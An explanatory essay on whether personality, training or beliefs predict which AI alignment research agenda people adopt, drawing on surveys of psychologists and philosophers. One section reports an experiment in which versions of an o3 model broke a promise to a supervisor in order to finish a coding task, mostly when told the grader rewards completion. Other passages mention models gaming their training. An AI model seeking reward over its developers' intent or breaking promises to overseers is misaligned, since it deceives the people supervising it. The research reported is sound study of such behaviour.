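# Do Methodological Temperaments Predict Which AI Alignment Agendas Researchers Adopt?

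## What the question asks

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Alignment is difficult today partly because developers do not write out a large language model's behaviour by hand. They reward outputs that score well and adjust the model until it produces more of them, but a model that has come to pursue high scores can look just like one that has come to pursue what its developers want. *Alignment is not solved* adds that many current methods rely on people being able to read and understand what models produce, as they still can, and that these methods will not work the same way once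 models act in ways people cannot follow.

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about how to work on it. Some look for definitions and theorems, some run experiments on existing models, and some reason in prose about systems that nobody has built yet. An alignment agenda is a sustained research programme of any of these kinds. What best predicts which agenda a researcher takes up? It could be personality and cognitive style, education and workplace, or beliefs about the problem that evidence could change. There is little direct evidence about alignment researchers, and much of the relevant evidence comes from studies of other scientists.

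### Formal, empirical and conceptual work

Researchers who take the formal approach look for definitions, theorems and provable guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is a clear current example. ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Its researchers want to estimate how a neural network will behave by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, instead of running it on many inputs. Testing on a sample of inputs may miss very rare failures.

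*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, illustrates the idea with arithmetic. Suppose someone wants to know what fraction of the whole numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Checking a random thousand and reporting the fraction in that sample assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC instead wants an estimate that starts from an argument that even and odd cases should balance out. Each number checked then changes the estimate only by its own tiny share of the total. The starting argument may be wrong, but ARC's researchers are betting that wherever such an argument fails, a better one exists that would explain the failure.

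Day to day, this means picking a type of network and a quantity, then working on the mathematics of estimating that quantity without sampling until the estimate beats sampling. ARC has done this for the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with accuracy averaged over possible settings of the weights. ARC is also still working out what the problem is. It calls the estimates it wants "mechanistic" but has no clear definition of the word. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a catalogue entry on this line of work, estimates that the group has between one and ten full-time researchers.

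The empirical approach is to experiment on existing AI models or measure them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, asked whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects its grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, when the model learns by trial and reward. Developers and grader usually favour the same behaviour, so the researchers needed cases where the two differed. They took an early and a late saved version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty,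 and the other on documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

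Those four percentages took a lot of work, and they are only part of the study. To test coding style, the team made 36 further-trained versions of each of four saved models and ran them on 14 sets of tasks. They wrote 24 descriptions of imaginary worlds, had a language model expand each into roughly 4,600 documents, vetted every description by hand, and revised the procedure extensively before the results became reliable. MATS, a ten-week fellowship that trains new AI safety researchers, looks for much the same habits in its empirical track, where applicants should be able to run experiments on real models, iterate quickly, and know which experiments are worth running.

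Researchers who take the conceptual approach reason in prose about how future systems could fail and what would prevent it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic on the values of its model Claude, broadly defines conceptual research in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) as research that neither experimental feedback nor formal methods can easily evaluate. His essay series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" is a current example, and he begins it by specifying that he means the problem as it applies to full-blown superintelligences. In other essays from the same period, he asks how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be and how people might control the options an AI can pursue. The work consists of drawing distinctions, writing drafts, and showing them to people. Parts of the opening essay began as notes on two public forums, and he presented the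 main content of another essay as a talk at two venues in 2025.

Many researchers mix these approaches. In MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, four of the six research streams listed under Theory for the winter 2027 fellowship also appear under Empirical. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads under selection, works it through in a toy model and then tests it on small language models. Reward-seeking, the behaviour in the o3 experiment, can also be studied mathematically. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning selects for it, and hypothesises that more diverse training makes it more likely.

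Not everyone divides the field into three. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* describes a spectrum from empirical to theoretical, with mathematics and conceptual argument together at the theoretical end. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses one non-empirical category and two empirical ones. If a survey has only one category for "theory", readers can't tell from it whether a trait goes with proving theorems or with philosophical argument, which may well attract different people.

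### Two readers of one result

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Tom, read the o3 result and both think the experiment is sound. Ines decides to build on it. The data on how reward-seeking grows came from a single reinforcement learning run and mostly from short programming tasks, so she wants to know whether the effect appears elsewhere and which changes to a model's training would reduce it. Tom decides to work on theory because he thinks experiments of this kind will not be enough. If a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing, penalising bad behaviour may only produce a model that is better at avoiding penalties.

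Both conclusions have defenders. Højmark and colleagues want AI companies to audit their models for reward-seeking throughout training, and researchers to build better ways of detecting it. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) does not discuss their experiment, but he treats the last few years of evidence about reward-seeking as part of the case for leading a theoretical programme. He argues that very capable models might game their training however developers set it up, and that every attempt to fix the problem by adjusting the training would then fail together.

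Four things could explain why Ines and Tom adopt different agendas. One is temperament, meaning the fairly stable personality and cognitive traits that affect which problems, methods and explanations a person finds satisfying. Tom may enjoy a problem that stays open for a year, while Ines may be unhappy without a result within a week.

Skill is what a person can do well, whether or not they enjoy it. One MATS mentor describes an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, and warns that an excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are useful. Skill depends on both aptitude and teaching, so it is not a rival explanation on its own.

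A researcher's training means the education, mentoring and work experience that give them their methods and standards of proof. Tom, for example, may have taken a doctorate in pure mathematics, among people who distrust any pattern that lacks a proof. Sociologists use the term "epistemic culture" for a group's shared practices for producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge.

Beliefs about the problem can turn out to be true or false. Ines and Tom may disagree about whether capable models will game their training however developers design it. The question is a crux if its answer would change what either of them works on. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has described a wider division of this sort, between an Engineering and a Philosophy worldview.

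These factors occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. MATS's description of its Theory track includes all four. MATS looks for people who are willing to stay with problems where finding the right formalisation is part of the work (temperament) and who have shown that they can do hard formal work (skill). It says strong candidates have come from fields such as mathematics, theoretical physics and formal philosophy (training). The track is based on the assumption that scaling up current experimental techniques will not settle some of the hardest issues (belief). Finding that the track's fellows like abstraction would therefore not show that this liking led them to join. The liking might even have developed last, since 80,000 Hours warns that enjoyment can follow expertise.

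A researcher can sometimes separate the factors by asking about them one at a time. *ARC's research agenda*, by a postdoc in mathematics who is moving into AI safety, separately assesses whether each theory-first organisation offers tractable mathematical work and whether that work would matter if the programme succeeded. Tractability depends a good deal on the researcher's own skills, but whether success would matter does not.

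### Three meanings of "predict"

"Temperament predicts agenda" can be a weak claim or a very strong one. In its weakest form, it means there is a correlation, so that researchers who score high on some trait are more likely to do, say, formal work. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Statisticians compute it by converting each person's two scores to standard deviations (a measure of spread) above or below the group average, multiplying them, and averaging the products across people.

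Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in the outcome that a straight-line forecast from the trait accounts for. With an r of 0.2, that share is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4% of the variation. The last column below gives the same numbers in terms of people, assuming that both the trait and the outcome follow bell curves.

| r | Variance explained | Of 100 people in the top half on the trait, number in the top half on the outcome |
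|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 |

An r of 0.2 can be real and still be little help in guessing what Tom will do. A person's agenda is also often a yes-or-no matter, which limits how high r can go. If one researcher in ten did formal work, and those researchers were the highest-scoring tenth on a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, r would still be just under 0.6.

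A stronger claim is that temperament improves the forecast even when the forecaster already knows a person's training and beliefs. This added prediction can be zero even when temperament and choice of agenda are correlated. In an invented example, a taste for abstraction correlates at 0.2 with formal work, a mathematics degree correlates at 0.5 with formal work, and the taste and the degree correlate at 0.4 with each other. Since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the link between taste and formal work is exactly as large as it would be if it existed only because mathematicians tend to have the taste, so the taste adds nothing to a forecast that already uses the degree. If the taste and the degree were uncorrelated, the taste would explain another 4% of the variance in formal work, on top of the 25% that the degree explains.

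The strongest claim is that temperament is a cause, so Tom would have been less likely to choose theory if he had had a different temperament in the same circumstances. Neither kind of number establishes this. A correlation can arise because years of proving theorems give people a taste for them. A trait can also be a cause even if it doesn't improve the prediction. In the invented example, the taste for abstraction might have led people to study mathematics, and a forecaster who already knows about the degree would then miss the taste's effect.

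### Three outcomes

Studies also conflate three separate outcomes, namely which agenda a person works on, which agendas they call promising, and how large they think the risk from AI is. Christiano is an example of how much the first two can differ. He is spending most of his time on ARC's theoretical agenda, which he gives about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Yet he thinks that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with only a bit of effort going to fundamentally new methods. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and his probability of an AI takeover is similar, which he calls partly a coincidence. A surveyor who recorded his job would class him as a theorist, but would get a rather different picture by asking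 how the field should divide its effort, and could not infer either answer from his estimate of the risk.

Such gaps can have ordinary causes. A person may pick an agenda because others neglect it, and Christiano believes others neglect ARC's agenda. A person may also take whatever job is available. 80,000 Hours notes that theoretical work offers fewer roles, and the empirical track is the largest at MATS. A trait could therefore correlate with the research people admire but hardly at all with the research they do.

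Temperament, training and workplaces, or beliefs could explain why Ines and Tom chose different agendas. If temperament explains it, they find different kinds of problem and explanation satisfying, and each would have leaned toward the same agenda whatever they had studied. If training and workplaces explain it, each is applying skills and standards of evidence learned from teachers, colleagues and employers. If beliefs explain it, they disagree about how alignment could fail and what would prevent it, and one of them would change agendas if evidence settled the disagreement.

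## The case that temperament guides the choice

The claim that temperament shapes intellectual positions is much older than AI research. In *Pragmatism* (1907), the philosopher and psychologist William James called the history of philosophy largely a clash of human temperaments. He argued that philosophers give only impersonal reasons for their conclusions because nobody accepts temperament as an argument, but that their temperament biases them more than any of those reasons do. In his view, a philosopher wants a universe that suits his temperament, believes any account of the universe that does, and privately thinks people of the opposite temperament are incompetent.

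James described two types. Tender-minded people go by principles and tend to be idealistic, optimistic and religious, while tough-minded people go by facts and tend to be materialistic, pessimistic and sceptical. Much of what he included in the types, such as religion and optimism, has little to do with research method, and he admitted that his groupings were somewhat arbitrary, so alignment theorists don't necessarily belong to the first type or experimenters to the second. He also had in mind people of very marked temperament, like Plato and Hegel. He thought that most people are a moderate mixture and hardly know their own preferences in abstract matters, and that some of them end up following the fashion or the most impressive philosopher nearby. His account therefore allows for colleagues to have a large influence on which agenda a researcher adopts.

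The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, made a similar claim about mathematics, where one might expect the need for proof to leave little room for temperament. He divided mathematicians into logicians, who advance one secure step at a time, and intuitionalists, who reach an answer quickly but sometimes get it wrong. Charles Méray, a logician, needed several pages to prove something equivalent to the fact that one can divide any angle into equal parts. Felix Klein, an intuitionalist, used a physical picture to decide whether a certain kind of function always exists on an abstract surface. He imagined the surface made of metal, with two of its points connected to a battery, and argued that current had to flow and that its distribution would define the function.

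Poincaré thought that mathematicians were born either logical or intuitive, not made so by education. His best evidence is a comparison of Joseph Bertrand and Charles Hermite, who attended the same school at the same time and came under the same influences. Bertrand lectured in constant motion, outlining figures in the air, while Hermite's eyes seemed to avoid the outside world. But two examples that Poincaré picked himself can't establish much, and by the end of his essay he had decided that Hermite did not rely on mental pictures but was not properly a logician either. He also thought that ancient geometers look intuitive to modern readers because readers in antiquity demanded less rigour. So even on his account, the mathematics a person publishes depends partly on what their community accepts as a proof.

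### From taste to agenda

Neither man explained in detail how a trait would lead to a research programme. *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* (Sulik, Rim et al., 2025) describes a plausible route, which starts with the problems that attract a person. One questionnaire on tolerance of ambiguity asks people whether a problem has little attraction for them unless they think it has a solution. Someone who strongly agrees might find ARC's work maddening, because its researchers are still working out what they mean by a "mechanistic" estimate.

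Traits could then affect where a person trains, since graduate students mostly choose their laboratory and may choose one whose approach already appeals to them. Once there, they become expert in its methods and the literature behind them, and learn less about the alternatives. By the time they pick their own projects, their taste, skills and colleagues may all favour the same kind of work.

Traits could also affect which explanations satisfy a person, so that two people with the same data and methods still disagree about what is left to explain. Ines and Tom both think the o3 experiment is sound. Ines may feel she understands reward-seeking once she can measure it and make it rise or fall, while Tom may feel that nobody understands it until somebody can derive it from how training works.

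Small leanings could compound along this route. Suppose a person can continue with formal work or leave it at four points: when choosing a degree, a supervisor, a first job and a first independent project. If people with a taste for proof are 20% more likely than others to continue at each point, they end up 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 2.1, times as likely to be doing formal work. Formal work may also strengthen the taste for proof, so a correlation among established researchers could reflect both selection and training.

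### A survey of 7,973 psychologists

The largest test of this idea comes from psychology. Sulik and colleagues collected 278,692 email addresses from articles in 2,066 psychology journals, sent out a survey and received 7,973 complete responses. The survey covered 16 themes on which they expected psychologists to disagree, and respondents moved a slider between two opposed positions on each. The themes included whether the key to human behaviour lies in its biological mechanisms, whether human cognition would be unrecognisable without language, and whether things like short-term memory really exist or are only theoretical constructs.

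Every theme had supporters at both extremes, though on some themes most respondents leaned the same way. For instance, most rejected the idea that people are rationally self-interested. But respondents split into two camps over whether constructs are real.

Respondents also completed 14 measures of cognitive traits. Besides tolerance of ambiguity, these included need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought) and cognitive structure (a wish for life to proceed logically and according to plan). Two others were object imagery (how vividly a person can picture a remembered scene) and spatial imagery (how easily they can rotate a shape in their head). The rest included verbal orientation, breadth of interest, and self-ratings of creative, analytic and practical ability. Respondents then listed their research areas, topics and methods, and many let the team link their answers to their publications.

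Fourteen traits and 16 themes make 224 possible correlations, so the team set a strict threshold for significance. The correlations that passed it ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 in size. Tolerance of ambiguity correlated with more themes than any other trait did. Psychologists who scored high on it were less likely to see people as rationally self-interested (r = −0.18), to think that constructs such as working memory really exist (−0.15), to find computers a useful analogy for the mind (−0.13), or to expect mathematical models to yield greater understanding (−0.12). They were more likely to prefer explanations that consider several mental processes together (0.12).

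Even the largest of these correlations, r = −0.18, accounts for only about 3% of the variance. Of 100 psychologists in the top half on tolerance of ambiguity, roughly 56 would be in the bottom half on belief in rational self-interest.

Sulik and colleagues came fairly close to studying the choice between formal and other work when they tried to predict which psychologists use computational or mathematical models. Their coefficients imply that a psychologist one standard deviation higher in spatial imagery has about 34% higher odds of using such models than a colleague who matches them on gender, on whether they work in cognitive psychology and on belief in the value of models. More vivid object imagery goes with about 10% lower odds. Belief in the value of models was a stronger predictor than either, at about 89% higher odds per standard deviation. Whether spatial imagery counts as temperament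 is less clear. Rotating shapes in one's head is a skill, and people may build models because they are good at it rather than because they find models satisfying.

### Comparing people in pairs

Single correlations don't show whether traits still help with prediction once we know what kind of psychologist someone is. To find out, Sulik and colleagues compared respondents in pairs. They treated each person's 16 slider positions as a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in 16-dimensional space. Two people's similarity score is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

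To calculate the similarity, one multiplies the two people's scores on each theme, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together. In an invented survey with only two themes and scores counted from the average, one person scores 1 and 1, and another scores 2 and 2. Their products add up to 4, and the arrows' lengths multiply to √2 × √8 = 4, so their similarity is 1. They lean the same way, though the second person leans more strongly. Someone who scores 1 and −1 has a similarity of 0 with both.

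Each pair of respondents gets separate scores for how similar their views, traits, research areas, methods and topics are. The 6,932 people in this analysis form about 24 million pairs. Similarity in traits correlated at 0.10 with similarity in views. For comparison, similarity in research area correlated at 0.22 with similarity in methods and at 0.13 with similarity in topics, and everyone would expect a researcher's area to be related to both.

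The team then put the predictors into one regression to estimate what each contributes when the others are held constant. They did the same for three measures of what people publish: their coauthors, the wording of their titles and abstracts, and the works they cite.

| Similarity in | Views on the 16 themes | Co-authors | Titles and abstracts | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research area | 0.026 | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.299 |
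| Methods | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Topics | 0.008 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.110 |
| Co-authors | not included | – | 0.090 | 0.240 |
| Views on the 16 themes | – | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Cognitive traits | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The column on views is good evidence for temperament. Trait similarity predicted similarity of views about half as strongly as shared methods did, and nearly as strongly as a shared research area. Two psychologists who study the same things in the same way are still a little more likely to agree if they have similar traits, so traits add some predictive power beyond methods and research area, at least for opinions.

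These coefficients look small partly because they are calculated across pairs of people. Suppose one trait and one view, both measured in standard deviations from the average, correlate at r across individuals. Multiplying two people's trait scores gives a crude measure of how alike their traits are, and multiplying their view scores does the same for their views. Across random pairs, those two products correlate at r × r, so a correlation of 0.3 between individuals becomes 0.09 between pairs. Correlations based on cosine similarity over many traits are more complicated but shrink in much the same way. A pairwise coefficient of 0.022 is therefore on a different scale from a correlation of 0.18, and the useful comparisons are within a column.

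The columns on publications give much weaker support to the idea that temperament guides the choice. A shared research area predicted similar citations nearly a hundred times as strongly as shared traits did. Controlling for area may hide some of the traits' influence, but the correlations were also tiny before any controls. Trait similarity correlated at 0.01 with similarity in both research area and topics, and at 0.03 with similarity in methods. Its correlation with similarity in citations rounded to zero.

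If small leanings added up over a career, people with similar minds should tend to end up in the same areas using the same methods, but in this survey they hardly did. Sulik and colleagues think their estimates are probably conservative, because the similarity scores mix traits that matter for a theme with traits that don't. A single well-chosen trait could predict better, as spatial imagery did for modelling. Still, the survey gives much stronger support for a link between temperament and the ideas psychologists find convincing than for a link between temperament and the work they do.

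### Small effects and a low response rate

Although correlations of this size in a sample of thousands could be noise, Sulik and colleagues argue that noise would not keep producing the same pattern. The themes about social environment, context and holistic explanation clustered together whether the team grouped themes by their links with methods, with traits or with gender. The team also simulated samples of 300 to 3,000 people and could detect the main associations in samples much smaller than their own.

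The team also considers how large an effect to expect, since a real effect can be too small to matter. They take correlations of 0.28 to 0.38 between personality and theoretical commitments as an upper estimate, because the study that found them covered fields from physics to anthropology, and two psychologists have more in common than a physicist and a sociologist. Their own earlier work found a correlation of 0.23 between political conservatism and distrust of science. Most people know whether their friends are conservative, but few know whether their friends think in scenes or in spatial layouts. The team expects the less visible trait to have weaker effects, because somebody would have noticed by now if such traits strongly constrained scientists' thinking.

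Imprecise measurement strengthens this defence a little. People who took the tolerance of ambiguity scale twice, six months apart, got scores that correlated at only 0.63. A common correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, which raises it from 0.18 to about 0.23. The underlying link may be stronger than the survey could show, but a forecaster guessing what Tom will work on has only Tom's noisy questionnaire score.

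The response rate was 3%. Comparable surveys of academics got between 2% and 4%, and some of the email addresses were out of date. Respondents and non-respondents had first published at about the same time (a median of 2009 against 2008), but respondents had published more (a median of six papers against three), and more of them were in the United States (48% against 40%, going by institutional addresses). Nobody knows the non-respondents' traits or opinions, so the two groups could not be compared on those. Psychologists with firm views and a curiosity about their own minds may have been the most likely to respond, which could have made the correlations too large or too small.

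### Other sciences and philosophy

The upper estimate comes from Babbage and Ronan (2000), in *Philosophical worldview and personality factors in traditional and social scientists*. They measured how far academics saw the world as mechanistic, roughly a machine understandable from its parts, or organismic, more like a developing whole. Social scientists leaned towards the organismic view and traditional scientists towards the mechanistic one, and each view was associated with a coherent set of personality traits. John Johnson and colleagues had made the general argument in 1988, in *Personality as the Basis for Theoretical Predilections*. Comparisons across such different fields can't show why the link exists, since a physicist and a sociologist also have different teachers and study different things.

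A smaller dispute within one field avoids part of that problem. Cognitive scientists have long argued over whether mental images contribute to thinking or are more like a by-product of it. According to Sulik and colleagues, earlier studies linked researchers' positions in this debate to how vivid their own mental images were. Here a trait predicts a theory, but taste may not be the reason. Researchers with vivid images have private evidence about imagery that others lack, so both groups may be reasoning sensibly from what they can observe.

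James first made his claim about philosophers, who have less data to settle their arguments than psychologists do, so if temperament matters anywhere, it should matter in philosophy. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) emailed a survey to 3,683 people at leading philosophy programmes and other major universities, and advertised it on a blog and social media. They analysed answers from 314 professional philosophers, including 264 professors. The survey included 30 standard questions about philosophical positions and measures of personality, well-being, life experiences and interest in numbers.

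Most of the preregistered hypotheses failed. Following James's two types, the researchers expected happier, more agreeable and more conscientious philosophers to reject naturalism more often. Rejecting naturalism here means leaning towards a cluster of views such as belief in God, a non-physical mind and a strong form of free will. Agreeableness correlated with this cluster at 0.07 and conscientiousness at 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. The well-being measures did no better. Overall, the researchers found little or no support for the idea that personality or demographics predict philosophical views.

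The exception was interest in numbers. Philosophers who liked numerical information were less drawn to the anti-naturalist cluster (r = −0.14) and more drawn to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results (0.22). Skill did not show the same pattern, since self-rated numerical ability and performance on three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers each correlated with consequentialism at only 0.07. This is one of the more interesting results in the literature on whether taste matters apart from talent, although it is a single correlation from one survey that tested a great many.

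The null results are weaker evidence against temperament than they look. A study of 314 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.16, but it will miss a correlation of 0.10 more often than not. Yaden and Anderson also measured each of the five main personality traits with just two questions. They could easily have missed effects as small as most of those in the psychology survey. Their results do make it unlikely that broad personality traits influence philosophers as strongly as James described.

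Specific cognitive traits may be better predictors than broad personality traits. *Thinking differently* (McKee, Boulhadi and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,254 people and found that those with philosophical training scored higher on measures of ADHD and inner speech, and lower on visual imagery, than those without. A statistical model distinguished philosophers from other people more accurately using such traits than using their answers to two famous thought experiments. The traits also correlated with those answers regardless of level of training. Traits were therefore associated with a person's field, unlike in the psychology survey. But philosophers differ from the general public far more than two kinds of psychologist differ from each other, and McKee and colleagues say the traits may reflect interest, aptitude or training.

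### Taste among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers sometimes talk openly about taste. John Wentworth, a theorist, published a postmortem of the field that dismissed nearly all of its research. One of the few exceptions he named was ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped to organise. In an online exchange about the postmortem, Gietelink Oldenziel defended much of the mainstream work. He conceded that AI psychology "doesn't align with a physicist's aesthetic" but thought that simply talking to a model about its feelings might prove valuable, because alignment is ultimately about the attitudes of artificial minds.

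The remark fits the temperament explanation quite well. It separates a method's appeal to a certain kind of mind from its usefulness, and implies that researchers may confuse the two. Gietelink Oldenziel also complained that some critics of mainstream work feel smugly superior, which is close to what James thought people of opposite temperaments feel about each other. He quoted another researcher, Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach but warned that it is easy to get caught up in beautiful ideas and fool oneself.

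This is weak evidence that temperament guides the choice. Gietelink Oldenziel says he favours mathematical research because it is neglected, tractable and potentially crucial, and evidence could count against each of those claims. He also accepts that theory may come too late and that more practical approaches may succeed. James would have answered that people always offer impersonal reasons, whatever actually moves them, but that answer applies equally to any reasons, so it can't show that temperament is behind these.

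The main objection to this case is that what holds for psychologists may not hold for alignment researchers. Psychologists study minds and can draw on experience of their own. Someone comfortable with ambiguity may doubt that people are rational calculators because they have noticed that they aren't one themselves. Alignment researchers have no such personal evidence about whether a neural network will game its training. Sulik and colleagues also chose psychology partly because it is a pluralistic field, where rival schools can coexist for decades.

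The particular traits don't transfer neatly to alignment researchers either. Among psychologists, tolerance of ambiguity went with less enthusiasm for mathematical models. For its Theory track, MATS seeks people who can do hard formal work and are willing to stay with problems that nobody has yet formalised. Using the psychologists' coefficients to predict who would join the track might therefore give the wrong sign for tolerance of ambiguity.

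The best reply is that the mechanism may carry over to alignment even if the coefficients do not. Sulik and colleagues expect similar patterns in other social and behavioural sciences, with different theories at stake, and potentially in harder sciences too, though they agree that this still has to be demonstrated. Poincaré's examples come from mathematics, though they may not count for much. Alignment may even leave more room for temperament than psychology does. Its conceptual researchers write about superintelligences that nobody can yet experiment on, and a person's sense of what counts as a satisfying argument has more influence when there are fewer results to contradict it.

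The field also draws on mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and machine learning engineers, who probably differ from one another more than psychologists do. If so, Sulik and colleagues' reasoning about effect sizes suggests that correlations among alignment researchers could exceed 0.18 and approach the 0.28 to 0.38 found across whole disciplines. Surveys of alignment researchers, such as one by the company AE Studio, are a better way to check this than extrapolating from psychologists. But if the correlations were larger because mathematicians and engineers have different temperaments, a forecaster who already knew what Tom had studied would learn much less from giving him a personality test.

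## The case that training and workplaces guide the choice

Knowing what Tom studied would help because a degree teaches more than facts and techniques. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and its 1969 postscript that students also learn to see which problems are alike. He noted that physics students regularly understand a chapter and still can't solve the problems at the end. They may know from Newton's second law that force equals mass times acceleration, but they have to work out what the force is. It is the whole weight, mg, for a falling stone, but only the part of the weight that pulls along the arc, mg sin θ, for a pendulum at an angle θ.

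Students solve model problems, which Kuhn called exemplars, until a new problem looks to them like one they have already solved. Experts who learned from different exemplars can then classify the same object differently, even when neither is wrong about how it behaves. Kuhn described an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said it was, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, and the physicist said it wasn't, because it has no molecular spectrum.

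ARC's puzzle about prime factors could serve as an exemplar. A newcomer who has worked through it may come to see any safety test as one more sample that could mislead. A newcomer who helped run the o3 experiment may instead see the same test as something to improve with a better comparison. Ines and Tom could therefore react differently to the same result even if they have the same temperament.

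Kuhn mostly had in mind mature sciences, whose students work through much the same problems. Alignment has no agreed set of exemplars, so many researchers bring their own from earlier studies, which could make a previous degree matter more. But Kuhn argued from history and his own experience as a physicist, and did not check how many students had chosen physics because they already liked that kind of problem.

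### What counts as a result

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years watching scientists at work for *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), which compares experimental physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with molecular biologists.

The physicists look for rare events that leave only traces in their detector, where many ordinary events can leave similar traces. They therefore spend much of their time studying the detector, including its noise and blind spots. They don't treat a measured value as a result until they have estimated its errors. A search that finds nothing can still give them a result, such as a minimum mass for a particle nobody has seen, because they know how likely they were to detect a lighter one.

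The molecular biologists work with cells and DNA that they can handle directly. When a procedure fails, they usually change something and try again until a version works, rather than stopping to find out why. Knorr Cetina compared this approach to blind variation followed by selection. A biologist also tends to have their own project and expects to be first author of the paper, whereas hundreds of physicists may sign one paper in alphabetical order.

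Both habits exist in alignment. Højmark and colleagues worked much like the biologists, revising their procedure until it gave reliable results. ARC's researchers, who worry about failures that no sample of inputs would contain, are closer to the physicists, who ask what a test could have missed. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, thinks the whole field should ask what its tests could have missed, because calling a model safe means claiming that something is absent. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers from areas such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that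 cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

Both of Knorr Cetina's groups do experiments, so the empirical approach to alignment might contain several cultures. But she chose two fields that differ about as much as laboratory sciences can, and she studied practices more than careers. We can't tell from her comparison whether a biologist who moved to CERN would come to think like a physicist.

### One community or several

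Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed explains that they began in 2022 by looking at who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, which was linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. They had often read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

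The team then analysed four ways this community produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. These groups include effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good, and people who study risks to humanity's survival. The team says that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what they read there, and keeps reading the forums' research in their spare time.

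This may explain why Ines and Tom both work on alignment, but not why they work on it differently. If everyone shares one culture, that culture can't predict who will prove theorems. Starting from one funder's grants also makes the people studied more likely to know each other and agree. The paper covers AI safety as a whole, so it doesn't rule out smaller cultures within the field.

If formal, empirical and conceptual researchers did have separate cultures, they would differ in where they publish, what convinces them, how newcomers learn, and why they reject each other's work. In idealised form, the three might look like this:

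| | Formal | Empirical | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | Theory conferences, mathematical papers | Preprints, social media, machine learning conferences | Forum essays, talks |
| Standard of proof | A theorem, or an estimate that beats sampling | An effect that survives controls and appears in several models | An argument that survives informed objections |
| Apprenticeship | Years of mathematics or physics, then a theorist's problems | Many experiments under a mentor, leading to a paper | Wide reading and long arguments with experts |
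| Reason to reject work | It may fail on cases nobody tested | It has no contact with a real model | It assumes away the hard part |

Apprenticeships with ARC and with Anthropic's mentors look different. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the programme's description of its mentors, ARC wants fellows with a strong mathematical background. They work in its office and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Fellows with Anthropic's mentors choose among empirical projects and usually become first or joint first author of a paper.

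Researchers also differ in their reasons for rejecting work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, dismisses ARC's approach on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions". Theorists tend to object that experimental results from today's models may not hold for future ones.

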